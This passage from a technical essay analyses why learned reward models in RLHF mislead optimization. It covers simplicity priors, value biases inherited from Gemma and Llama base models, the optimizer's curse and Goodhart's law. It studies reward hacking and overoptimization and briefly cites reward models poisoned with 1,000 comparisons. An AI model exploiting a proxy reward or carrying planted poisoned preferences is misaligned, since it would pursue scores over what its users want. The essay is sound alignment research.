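where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with that probability. Under a universal prior, the learner would need about 81,000 comparisons before helpfulness caught up with length. Nvidia's researchers used 82,000 pairs in total. If helpfulness needs 100,000 extra bits, the number rises to about 810,000.

A real learner would move from one reward to the other through compromises, such as length with a penalty for obvious errors. The 2023 preprint cites several studies in which networks learned simple patterns early in training and complex ones later. A reward model trained for a single pass may therefore stop while its scores still depend on length. The seven-input experiments support this, since the strongly biased network most often settled on a function simpler than the target. Mingard and colleagues themselves mention that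 a simplicity bias does harm in shortcut learning, where a network relies on a simple pattern that works on the sample data but fails elsewhere.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for the opposite preference on hard problems. If engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, it probably has no trivial solution, so an apparently simple one is likely to depend on superficial features of the dataset, even if it does well on held-out data from the same source. The paper proposes training a small network first, because if a small network can solve the task, the data probably contain a shortcut. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a tiny model given little more than length and formatting. If it predicts most of the human choices, matching those choices is weak evidence that the large model has learned anything better. The preference for complexity can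 go too far, though, because some simple rewards are right. For example, a short program can check whether the answer to an arithmetic question is correct.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, cite work from 2023 to 2025 showing that reward models often give too much weight to features such as length, phrasing and style. They attribute this to both noisy, inconsistent annotations and the tendency of deep networks to exploit shortcuts.

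These findings don't show how much of the problem comes from the network's prior. If annotators prefer long answers even when they are no better, a reward model that favours length has learned its data correctly. The informative pairs are those in which people choose a shorter, more helpful response. If the reward model still prefers the longer one after training on enough of these pairs, the network's bias is the likelier cause. If such pairs are rare, which response the model prefers depends on the network's prior.

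Duan and colleagues propose a new prior as a remedy. They replace the usual output layer with a sum of hidden factors, $r=\sum_k\theta_k\Phi_k$. The activity $\theta_k$ varies by response, the weight $\Phi_k$ is shared across responses, and neither can be negative. Gamma distributions over both push most of them towards zero, so few factors are active in any response and few matter overall. The researchers report that this substantially reduced overoptimization and made the reward model more robust on unfamiliar data.

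Their prior is itself a preference for simplicity, and it isn't obvious why it should favour the right factors. Suppose again that accuracy and length always rise together and that their weights must add up to 2. A sparse prior gives more probability to putting all the weight on one of them than to splitting it equally, but it gives the same probability to choosing accuracy as to choosing length. The improvement must then come from the data or from the features that the language model supplies. Sparsity may still help by removing many small, accidental influences, such as a liking for certain phrases, but a sparse reward can keep a single strong shortcut like length. No preference for simplicity separates what people value from the mistakes they make in choosing.

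In the example with 10,000 bits, the learner has to build the idea of helpfulness from nothing. The networks in the Oxford experiments also start without prior knowledge, because their initial weights are random. A reward model starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text about what people find helpful, so the extra description it needs could be much shorter.

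## The case that pretraining supplies the prior

In a new reward model, only the output layer has random weights. On one view, the language model underneath is the prior that matters in practice. It already represents politeness, medical risk and many other concepts, so the reward model can learn a reward that depends on them from a few thousand comparisons. A reward that is hard to express in those concepts could need far more data. If this view is right, a developer who chooses Meta's Llama models over Google's Gemma models is also choosing a prior, usually without examining it.

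### Why the starting model acts as a prior

The clearest case is a reward model in which the language model's weights never change. In one experiment, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses Gemma 2 to turn each prompt and response into a fixed list of features, and trains only the output layer. With a Gaussian prior on that layer's weights, the reward model is a Gaussian process whose kernel comes entirely from the language model.

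Suppose a reward has to separate two kinds of response by 2 units. If one of the features differs by 4 between them, a weight of 0.5 is enough. If the only feature that distinguishes them differs by 0.2, the weight must be 10. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the probability density at 10 is nearly $5\times10^{21}$ times lower than at 0.5. Pretraining set these feature differences, so it made the first reward far more probable than the second under the same prior on weights.

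The features also determine what the comparisons imply about responses that nobody compared. Suppose training gives a weight of 2 to a feature that roughly means "good answer". In one language model, "freedom" has a value of 0.8 on this feature and "love" has 0.5, while in another the values are reversed. A reward model built on the first then scores "freedom" 0.6 higher than "love", and one built on the second does the reverse. Both can fit the training data equally well, and neither word needs to have appeared in any comparison. In Gaussian-process terms, the starting language model supplies the kernel rather than the mean, because the output layer starts at random and the difference is not left over from the initial scores.

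Most developers also train the features. Where fine-tuning behaves like a fixed kernel, as Malladi and colleagues found it can, pretraining still sets the distances between inputs. With enough data, though, fine-tuning can do things that fixed features can't. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) showed this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models with frozen and adjustable features, then tested them on held-out pairs from the training source and on HHH-Alignment, a set of unfamiliar prompts about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

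| Training pairs | Frozen, familiar | Fine-tuned, familiar | Frozen, unfamiliar | Fine-tuned, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 73.4 |

Fifty times as much data barely improved the frozen model, which suggests that its hypothesis class contained no good reward for these pairs. But with only 8,000 pairs, the fine-tuned model did worse than the frozen one on the unfamiliar prompts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the randomly initialized output layer, which distorts the pretrained features early in training. The two models did about equally well on a second unfamiliar test, so the evidence that fine-tuning hurts is weak.

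Their own method is a compromise that keeps the language model's original output layer next to the new one and adds a small penalty if the features become worse at generating the preferred responses. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 78.7 per cent on the unfamiliar prompts, higher than ordinary training did with 400,000. This strongly supports treating pretrained features as a useful prior, at least at this model size.

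### What ten reward models score highly

None of this shows which values the starting model contributes. To find out, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the response, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. This is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token responses.

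They applied it to ten leading open reward models. Three came from Yang and colleagues, who had trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its top scores to versions of "love", while the Llama model scored "freedom" highest.

Two examples prove little, and the 2025 paper's statistics were ambiguous. In a regression on how similarly the ten models ranked tokens, a model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard had a coefficient of 0.69, and its base model had a coefficient of 0.05. But the two factors overlap, because the three highest-placed models all used the largest Gemma.

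Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the difference properly. They used the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. Scoring whole vocabularies on every prompt would have taken too much computation, so the main test used words from two dictionaries that psychologists had validated. One dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). The other covers five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

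In response to a prompt for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing. This reversal rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that one family gives higher scores to certain words whatever the prompt.

The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 in Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The groups overlap a great deal. If both follow bell curves and $d$ is 0.4, a random draw from the higher group exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61 per cent of the time.

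The contrast is sharper among the highest-scoring tokens, which are the ones optimization favors. The top ten tokens for the Gemma-based models included on average five communion words and no agency words, while those for the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, since their top ten still had more communion words than agency words.

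The results for moral themes are weaker. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative prompts, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may arise because one family tends to score these words higher whatever the prompt.

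### The reward implied by two language models

If reward models inherit this bias from the language models they are built on, those language models should show it too. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so at least part of it comes from pretraining.

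They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward function. Suppose a developer starts from a policy $\pi_1$ and trains it to maximize a reward $r$ minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_1$. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

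$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response scores higher. The rest is the implicit reward, a scaled log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The formula applies even if neither model was trained from the other. For example, with Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

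The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. If Gemma gives a junk token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-9}$, the log-ratio is 6.9. A word that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 gets only 1.6, although the second change is the one a user would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second. The junk token now scores about $3\times10^{-9}$ and the word about 0.48. To check the score, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer such prompts with ten words like "obedience" and "hierarchy". On new prompts in the same format, the score put exactly those words in its top ten.

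For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The search did not use a word list, so this is good evidence that the contrast is one of the largest between the two families on this prompt.

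This isn't yet an explanation, because a reward model discards the output layer that produced these probabilities. The lean must also be present in the features that remain. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future interpretability work.

### How much data it takes to override the starting model

The ten public reward models differ in training data and methods as well as base model. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, loss and settings for both. Each run made two passes through the data with LoRA at rank 32. One pair of runs used 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and four others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

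In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, after 16,000 comparisons. It narrowed over the next three checkpoints as the two models moved towards each other, then levelled off with Llama still higher on agency and Gemma on communion. Gemma's scores rose for words like "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while Llama's rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "decision".

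| Reward models compared | Comparisons | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 77,000 | Open, narrowing with more data |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Largely closed |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Open |
| Yang and colleagues' Gemma and Llama models | 632,000, then Skywork | Open |

Two learners with different priors who see the same evidence should move closer together, as these did, and more evidence should bring them closer still. The second row can be read as the strength of the prior, about 100,000 comparisons, but that number depends on how many of the comparisons are informative as well as on the starting models. Most preference data concern coding, facts and everyday requests, and provide little evidence about freedom and love.

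Reward models learn much faster from more targeted data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models trained on 1,000 deliberately poisoned comparisons favoured harmful responses to new questions more strongly than language models trained on the same pairs. If one in a hundred general comparisons bears on agency and communion, 100,000 of them also contain about 1,000 informative ones. That fraction is a guess, but it shows how the two figures could be consistent.

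The levelling-off in the Skywork runs is weaker evidence than it seems for a prior that resists further training. It began about a third of the way through, before the first pass had finished. By then the network fit many pairs well, and such pairs produce only small updates. And the second pass only repeated the same comparisons. The plateau could mean that the remaining comparisons contained no information about these words.

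Alibaba's Qwen fits the simple reading worst. The reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and its gap with Llama seemed to widen during training on Skywork. The gap shouldn't widen if the training comparisons only reduce an initial bias. It can widen if the models have different kernels, because the same comparison then raises the scores of different words in each model. So "overriding the prior" is misleading if it suggests a fixed bias that every comparison reduces.

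The last row isn't comparable with the others, because Yang and colleagues' penalty is meant to preserve the pretrained features and probably preserves whatever values come with them. Training still changed these models. According to the Gemma version's model card on Hugging Face, the final stage on Skywork raised its RewardBench score from 81.0 to 88.4. That stage used the ordinary loss without the penalty, and the gap remained after it too.

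The controlled runs also have confounds. The Llama model is somewhat larger than the Gemma one, and the two split text into tokens differently, so even a word that is one token for both may play a different role in each. Adapter rank can't explain the gap, since it was 32 for both, but it may have limited how much training could change either model. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) cites a proof that bounds the difference between LoRA's kernel and that of full fine-tuning, which makes a large effect from limited rank less likely where the kernel description holds. Each point in the comparison of data quantities is also a single trained model, and the comparison covers only two dimensions of value.

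Both starting models had also been through instruction tuning, by different companies. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) show that this stage can matter a lot. A reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 on RewardBench, while one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 83.2. On the safety questions, the scores were 64.7 and 84.6. The prior therefore comes from instruction tuning as well as pretraining, even if the lean towards agency or communion already exists in the raw models. A cleaner experiment would pretrain two otherwise identical models on different text, give them the same instruction tuning, and fit both to the same comparisons.

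### Persistence in the optimized models

Language models trained with these rewards show a similar inheritance. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models scenes in which someone must comment on, say, a friend's bad cake. They used each model's choice between phrases such as "terrible" and "not amazing" to infer how much weight it gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing to be either. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two feedback datasets with two methods, making eight combinations.

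The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The choice of feedback data moved the weights in the expected direction, but the Qwen and Llama models mostly didn't converge. Qwen kept a higher weight on being informative. One measure did converge under one of the training methods, reaching about 0.7 for every combination. Training lasted only a single pass, so these results show that the base model's influence persists through a normal amount of training, but not whether more training would remove it.

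The training method also matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have different political preferences, with answers ranging from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, and then tried to restore balance. Further training on example answers succeeded from every starting point when the new data were roughly balanced. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, left the copies close to where they had started, and an extreme copy needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced.

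DPO's formula explains this, because it replaces a reward model's score with the implicit reward, using the starting model as $\pi_1$. If people split evenly between two answers, the best fit gives both the same implicit reward, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the starting model, however much balanced data is added. A separate reward model has no term for the starting model in its loss, so balanced data would pull its two scores together. But the reinforcement learning that follows usually penalizes distance from the starting model, so a base model's values can enter through both the reward and the penalty.

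Researchers have begun to edit reward models directly. *SteerRM* (2026) finds internal features that respond to presentation and suppresses them when the model scores a response. This raised accuracy on the hard part of one benchmark by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts the output layer to reduce its dependence on attributes such as length and confidence. Both target style, where most people agree on what counts as an error. Editing a model's tendency to favour freedom or love would first require someone to decide how much of each is right. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) instead tries to keep more of the starting model, tying a reward model's features to a frozen pretrained copy so that it transfers better to new kinds of preference.

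### Inherited knowledge and inherited values

On the favourable view, pretraining supplies knowledge that no hand-written prior could contain. In the earlier example, helpfulness needed 10,000 more bits of description than length, and the learner needed about 81,000 comparisons to make up the difference. If a language model already represents most of what people mean by helpful, the extra description might be only 100 bits, and about 810 comparisons would be enough. These bit counts are invented, but Yang and colleagues' results point the same way. Preserving the pretrained features helped more on unfamiliar prompts than having ten times as much data.

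Less favourably, the same features carry values nobody chose. Yang and colleagues' smaller Llama model and their Gemma model score 90.9 and 88.4 on RewardBench, so a developer comparing them would see two good reward models and no sign that they differ on freedom and love. An ensemble built on one base model wouldn't reveal the lean either, if all its members share it. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is "as much a consideration of values as of performance".

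Some of what carries over is wrong. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that eight of the ten reward models scored more common words higher as answers to the "worst thing" prompt, even after controlling for how positive or negative the words were. Being common doesn't make a word a better answer, and they suspect the bias comes from pretraining, where models learn to predict common words. Other faults probably come from the preference data. Yang and colleagues' Gemma and Llama models both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Because the fault appears with both base models, the preference data they share is the likely source, and the 2025 paper attributes it to how often such words appear in rejected responses.

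Pretrained features are the best available explanation of what a reward model assumes before it sees any comparisons, but they are a poor substitute for the universal prior's guarantees. Although the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, switching languages changes the length of any program by at most the length of a translator, so it changes a reward's weight by at most a fixed factor. No such limit is known for switching the pretrained model from Llama to Gemma.

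## What overoptimization can and cannot prove about a prior

When Gao and colleagues optimized a proxy reward hard enough, the gold reward fell. A learner with the right prior gets, on average, exactly the reward it predicts, and searching through more options never makes its average result worse. The fall is therefore evidence of some fault, but the fault need not be in the proxy's prior (its built-in preferences). A prior can also be badly wrong without changing any of the learner's choices.

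### Why a correct learner isn't disappointed

Let $D$ be everything the learner has observed, $\theta_i$ the true reward of option $i$, and $m_i=\mathbb E[\theta_i\mid D]$ its posterior mean. The learner chooses the option $I$ with the highest posterior mean. Once $D$ is fixed, so is the choice, and if the prior and observation model are right, the expected true reward of the chosen option is $m_I$. Averaging over everything the learner might have observed gives

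$$\mathbb E[\theta_I]=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[\theta_I\mid D]\big]=\mathbb E[m_I]$$

The number of options doesn't appear in the derivation, so the equality holds for the best of any number of options. Aouad and colleagues prove the equality for any policy when the proxy is the posterior mean, which covers best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence.

More search also can't lower the expected true reward. With $n$ options, this is the expected value of the largest of $m_1,\dots,m_n$, and adding an option can't lower the maximum.

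The result holds only on average over true rewards, weighted by the prior, so the learner can still do badly on a particular true reward. It also requires that the list of candidate responses carry no information that the learner ignores. Aouad and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that the candidates are independent of the true rewards and the comparisons. If someone who knew the learner's mistakes had picked the candidates, a high score would mean much less.

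### The optimizer's curse, and a wrong prior that does no harm

Most estimates aren't posterior means. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, considered a decision-maker who estimates each option's value without bias and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, because the highest estimate is partly luck. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

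The curse weakens when one option really is better than the rest. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart.

An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value. The decision-maker knows the estimate and not the true value, and so needs the posterior mean, which is right on average for a given estimate. Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by it.

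Suppose true values are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, each score adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the learner picks the highest-scoring of 100 options. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, and the largest of 100 standard Gaussian draws averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 3.55. Half the variance of the scores comes from true differences, so the correct posterior mean is half the score. For the winner, the posterior mean and the true value both average 1.77.

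*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the overstatement. If we ignore any error in the baseline, the overstatement is $(1-h^2)\,\sigma\kappa$, where $h^2$ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true differences, $\sigma$ is the scores' standard deviation and $\kappa$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard Gaussian draws. Here that is $0.5\times1.41\times2.51$, which is again 1.77.

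A learner with a wrong prior, under which true values have a variance of 4, multiplies each score by 4/5 instead of 1/2 and predicts 2.84 for the winner, which is 60 per cent too high. But it picks the same option, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. With 10,000 options, its prediction rises to 4.36 and the true value to 2.72, so the result improves even though the gap between them grows.

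The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a 2026 post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and that the decision itself may be fine. A widening gap between proxy and gold reward therefore shows that the proxy's predictions are inaccurate, but not that optimization has done harm.

In this example, the learner could discover its mistake without seeing any true values. Its prior implies that scores have a variance of $4+1=5$, while the actual scores have a variance of 2. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving prompts, uses a result called Tweedie's formula that exploits this. If $f$ is the distribution of scores $y$ and the noise has variance $s^2$, then

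$$\mathbb E[\theta\mid y]=y+s^2\,\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y)$$

For Gaussian scores with a variance of 2 and noise with a variance of 1, the formula gives the right answer, $y-y/2$, without a stated prior. But it requires the noise level, which can't be determined from the scores alone. A variance of 2 could be equal parts truth and noise, or nearly all noise. Researchers can estimate the noise by asking several annotators about the same pair and measuring how often they disagree, but that won't detect a mistake the annotators share.

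### What scarce data can do

If the learner has no data, every posterior mean equals the prior mean, so the choice is arbitrary and the expected gain over the starting policy is zero, not negative. In the example above, the winner's true value is $2.51/\sqrt{1+v}$ when the noise has variance $v$. This value falls from 1.77 at $v=1$ to 0.79 at $v=9$ and 0.25 at $v=99$, but at every noise level it rises with the number of options.

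Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$. With $\sigma$ for the spread of true rewards and $p$ for the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.01$, 10,000 comparisons can support a gain of at most about 3.3, and a million comparisons raise this limit only to about 4.5. When $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization leaves the limit unchanged. For a correctly specified Bayesian learner, scarce data alone can make the average true reward level off early but cannot make it fall.

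Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that seems to contradict this. They model a designer who conveys a limited number of bits about the true reward to a very capable agent. Under their conditions, the agent does worse than a policy chosen with no information. They compare that policy to a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and does nothing further.

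But their agent maximizes a fixed proxy. An agent that maximized the posterior mean reward, given the designer's message and its own knowledge of the environment, could always pick the uninformed policy, so on average it would do no worse than that policy. The theorem's conditions hold only if the world already suits people much better than an arbitrary arrangement would. That is evidence about what people want, and the proxy leaves it out. So the theorem is a warning against treating a learned reward as final, and it applies to how developers use reward models now. It doesn't show that having little data is enough to cause a fall.

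### A fall with the right prior

To produce a fall, we keep the same distribution of true values, with a variance of 1, and the learner knows this distribution. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99 per cent of the options and 5 for the other 1 per cent, which might be responses in a style that annotators seldom saw. The learner wrongly believes that all options are equally noisy, so it chooses by raw score.

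| Options searched | Winning raw score | True value, choosing by raw score | True value, choosing by posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 12.8 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

A set of ten options usually includes no noisy ones, so choosing by raw score works well. A set of ten thousand includes about 100 noisy options, and one of these almost always has the highest score. That score, 12.8, is nearly all noise. As the number of options grows, the true value of the chosen option rises at first and then falls, as the gold reward does in overoptimization.

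The last column comes from a learner that uses each option's noise level. It multiplies ordinary scores by $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$ and noisy ones by $1/(1+25)$, about 0.04. A noisy option then needs a score about 21 times as high to beat an ordinary one, and more search keeps helping.

A learner that can't tell which options are noisy can still avoid the fall in true value if it knows how common noisy options are. A score of 3 then implies a true value of about 2.3 on average, a score of 4 implies 1.7, and a score of 5 implies only 0.3, because nearly all scores of 5 come from noisy options. The learner should therefore prefer an option that scores 3 to one that scores 5. If every option had the same level of Gaussian noise, a higher score would always imply a higher true value.

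Charity evaluation has the same problem. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated 15 well-studied interventions and 15 speculative ones. Their true effects had the same spread, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative intervention 93 per cent of the time, and ignoring the speculative ones saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinking each estimate according to its error did better than either. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a similar effect in admissions, where a fixed raw-score threshold admits too many people from the group with noisier scores.

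A fall in true reward doesn't require random noise either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small model in which the proxy overrates a rare, poor output. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as more of the samples include the rare output. When the proxy's largest error is on a common output, the true reward falls from the start. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how often the starting policy produces the overrated outputs.

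After the fall shown in the table, the true value recovers to about 0.8 with a million options, because even a very noisy Gaussian score contains some information. If the errors have long tails, it may never recover. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) finds this in a model of competing firms, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves it more generally.

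### Whether Bayesian reasoning escapes Goodhart's law

Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* starts from Stuart Armstrong's claim that an agent can defeat Goodhart's law by keeping a probability distribution over objectives instead of committing to one. Demski had earlier made a similar but narrower claim about regressional Goodhart, or the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists this category alongside three others: extremal, where the link between score and goal breaks down at extreme values; causal, where raising the score doesn't bring about the goal; and adversarial, where someone exploits the score.

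In the essay, Demski withdraws the claim but accepts the result derived above. If the true utility function is drawn from the learner's distribution, maximizing expected value is the best strategy and removes every kind of Goodhart problem. The disagreement is over whether anyone could write down a prior for which that assumption is justified.

Demski's first argument is that a weighted average of somewhat wrong functions is another somewhat wrong function. This is a good argument when the functions share an error, as reward models built on one language model may. It is incomplete if their errors differ, because an average with the right weights has a guarantee that none of the individual functions has.

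Demski uses "calibration" to mean that a learner should notice when its estimates are systematically too high and correct them. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee this if no hypothesis in the class is true. In the replies, Demski imagines a learner that finds that options it estimates above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average. Once it corrects for this, the options it ranks highest will have estimates of about 0.989. In the example with noisy options, a calibrated learner would likewise find that options scoring 5 are worth little. But only about one option in 600 scores above 5, so checking 1,000 random options would find only one or two of them. This supports Demski's view that calibration helps with the regressional problem but leaves the extremal one largely unsolved.

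The longest discussion in the replies is about hypotheses that get outvoted. Suppose the true utility function has a weight of 0.4. Option A is worth 1 on every hypothesis, while option B is worth 0 on the true one and 2 on all the others. B's expected value is 1.2, so the learner prefers it. One commenter answers that when a plan rates very badly under a plausible hypothesis, it is worth asking a person first. Demski agrees, but expects the useful questions to run out while several hypotheses remain, after which the learner will optimize whatever mixture is left. Armstrong replies that the loss should be limited if the true utility function drops steeply when something important is missing. Demski also mentions multiplying the utilities, each raised to the power of its weight, which would give B a score of 0 and lead the learner to choose A.

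If the weight of 0.4 is right, though, choosing B isn't a mistake, because it doubles the value in six cases out of ten. Researchers usually test against one fixed gold reward. If that happens to be the hypothesis with a weight of 0.4, a stronger search that finds B lowers the gold reward from 1 to 0, even though the learner has the right prior and has calculated correctly. A fall against a single gold reward is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong prior than a fall that recurs across many different ones.

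Demski favours quantilization, which picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the top one. This protects a learner whose prior may be wrong, though a learner with the right prior would gain nothing from it on average. Demski also likes that it permits more optimization as the learner becomes more certain.

### Four explanations for one curve

At least four different learners could have produced the falling column in the table.

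The first has the right prior and every noise level, but outputs the single most likely value of each option given its score alone, which is the raw score no matter how noisy the option is. Standard reward models use this kind of point estimate.

Another learner tries to compute the posterior but approximates it badly. For example, it might use the average noise level for every option, which shrinks all its estimates by the same factor and keeps their order. The *AISC team report* predicts that limits on computation will cause errors of this general kind.

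A learner with a wrong prior might know the noise levels but believe the true values of the 1 per cent have a standard deviation of 25. It would multiply their scores by 0.96 and get the same true value of 0.5 at 10,000 options. The last learner has a wrong observation model and believes no score has noise above 0.5.

The curve alone can't tell these apart, but they predict different results when researchers change something.

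| Explanation | More data | Larger model | Better averaging over possible rewards | Noisier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Smaller fall where the data are informative | No clear prediction | Fall mostly disappears | Larger fall |
| Poor approximation to the posterior | Smaller fall where the data are informative | Often a larger fall, since the posterior is harder to compute | Fall shrinks as the approximation improves | Larger fall |
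| Wrong prior or class | Smaller fall if comparisons expose the error; no cure if the class excludes the truth | Fall changes, and shrinks if the class was too small | Fall remains | Larger fall, but some fall even with perfect labels |
| Wrong observation model | Fall remains or grows | Fall remains, and may grow as the model fits annotators' errors more closely | Fall remains | Larger fall if the learner doesn't expect the noise |

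These are tendencies, and two faults can occur together. Using a point estimate is also sometimes harmless. If the posterior is Gaussian, its most probable value is also its mean, so a reward model that trains only the output layer, with the right amount of weight decay, may come close to the posterior mean.

Changing the model size is the least useful of the four tests. A larger network has a different function class, prior and quality of approximation, so any of these could explain a change in how far true reward falls. Adding data is not much more useful, since three of the explanations predict that it would bring some improvement.

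Improving the averaging without changing the prior or the labels separates the first two explanations from the last two. Researchers often also penalize uncertain responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that several such penalties are versions of one formula, which for a Gaussian posterior subtracts $\sigma^2/2\beta$ from the mean, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. If the posterior is correct, optimizing the plain mean already gives the highest expected true reward at any given KL divergence. So if an uncertainty penalty does better on average, the original mean was wrong, though the improvement doesn't show why. If the penalty doesn't help, that doesn't prove the prior is to blame, because the uncertainty estimates may be poor. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an ensemble of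 five reward models estimates the variance with a typical error of 71 per cent.

Researchers can rule out a wrong observation model by generating the labels from the rule the learner assumes. Aouad and colleagues did this in some of their experiments, drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry rule applied to the gold rewards, which made about a third of the labels disagree with the gold ranking. In their noiseless experiments, the response with the higher gold reward always won, so the labels didn't follow the rule that the proxy's training assumes.

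Researchers could also ensure that the prior is correct by drawing many gold rewards from the learner's prior. For each gold reward, they would generate labels from the assumed rule, train a proxy on them and optimize it. If the gold reward still fell on average, the cause would have to be the point estimate or the approximation. This test is straightforward for a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, and for a reward model that trains only its output layer, because researchers can draw that layer's weights at random. Nobody knows how to draw a reward from the prior of a fully fine-tuned language model.

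## What happens when learned rewards are optimized hard

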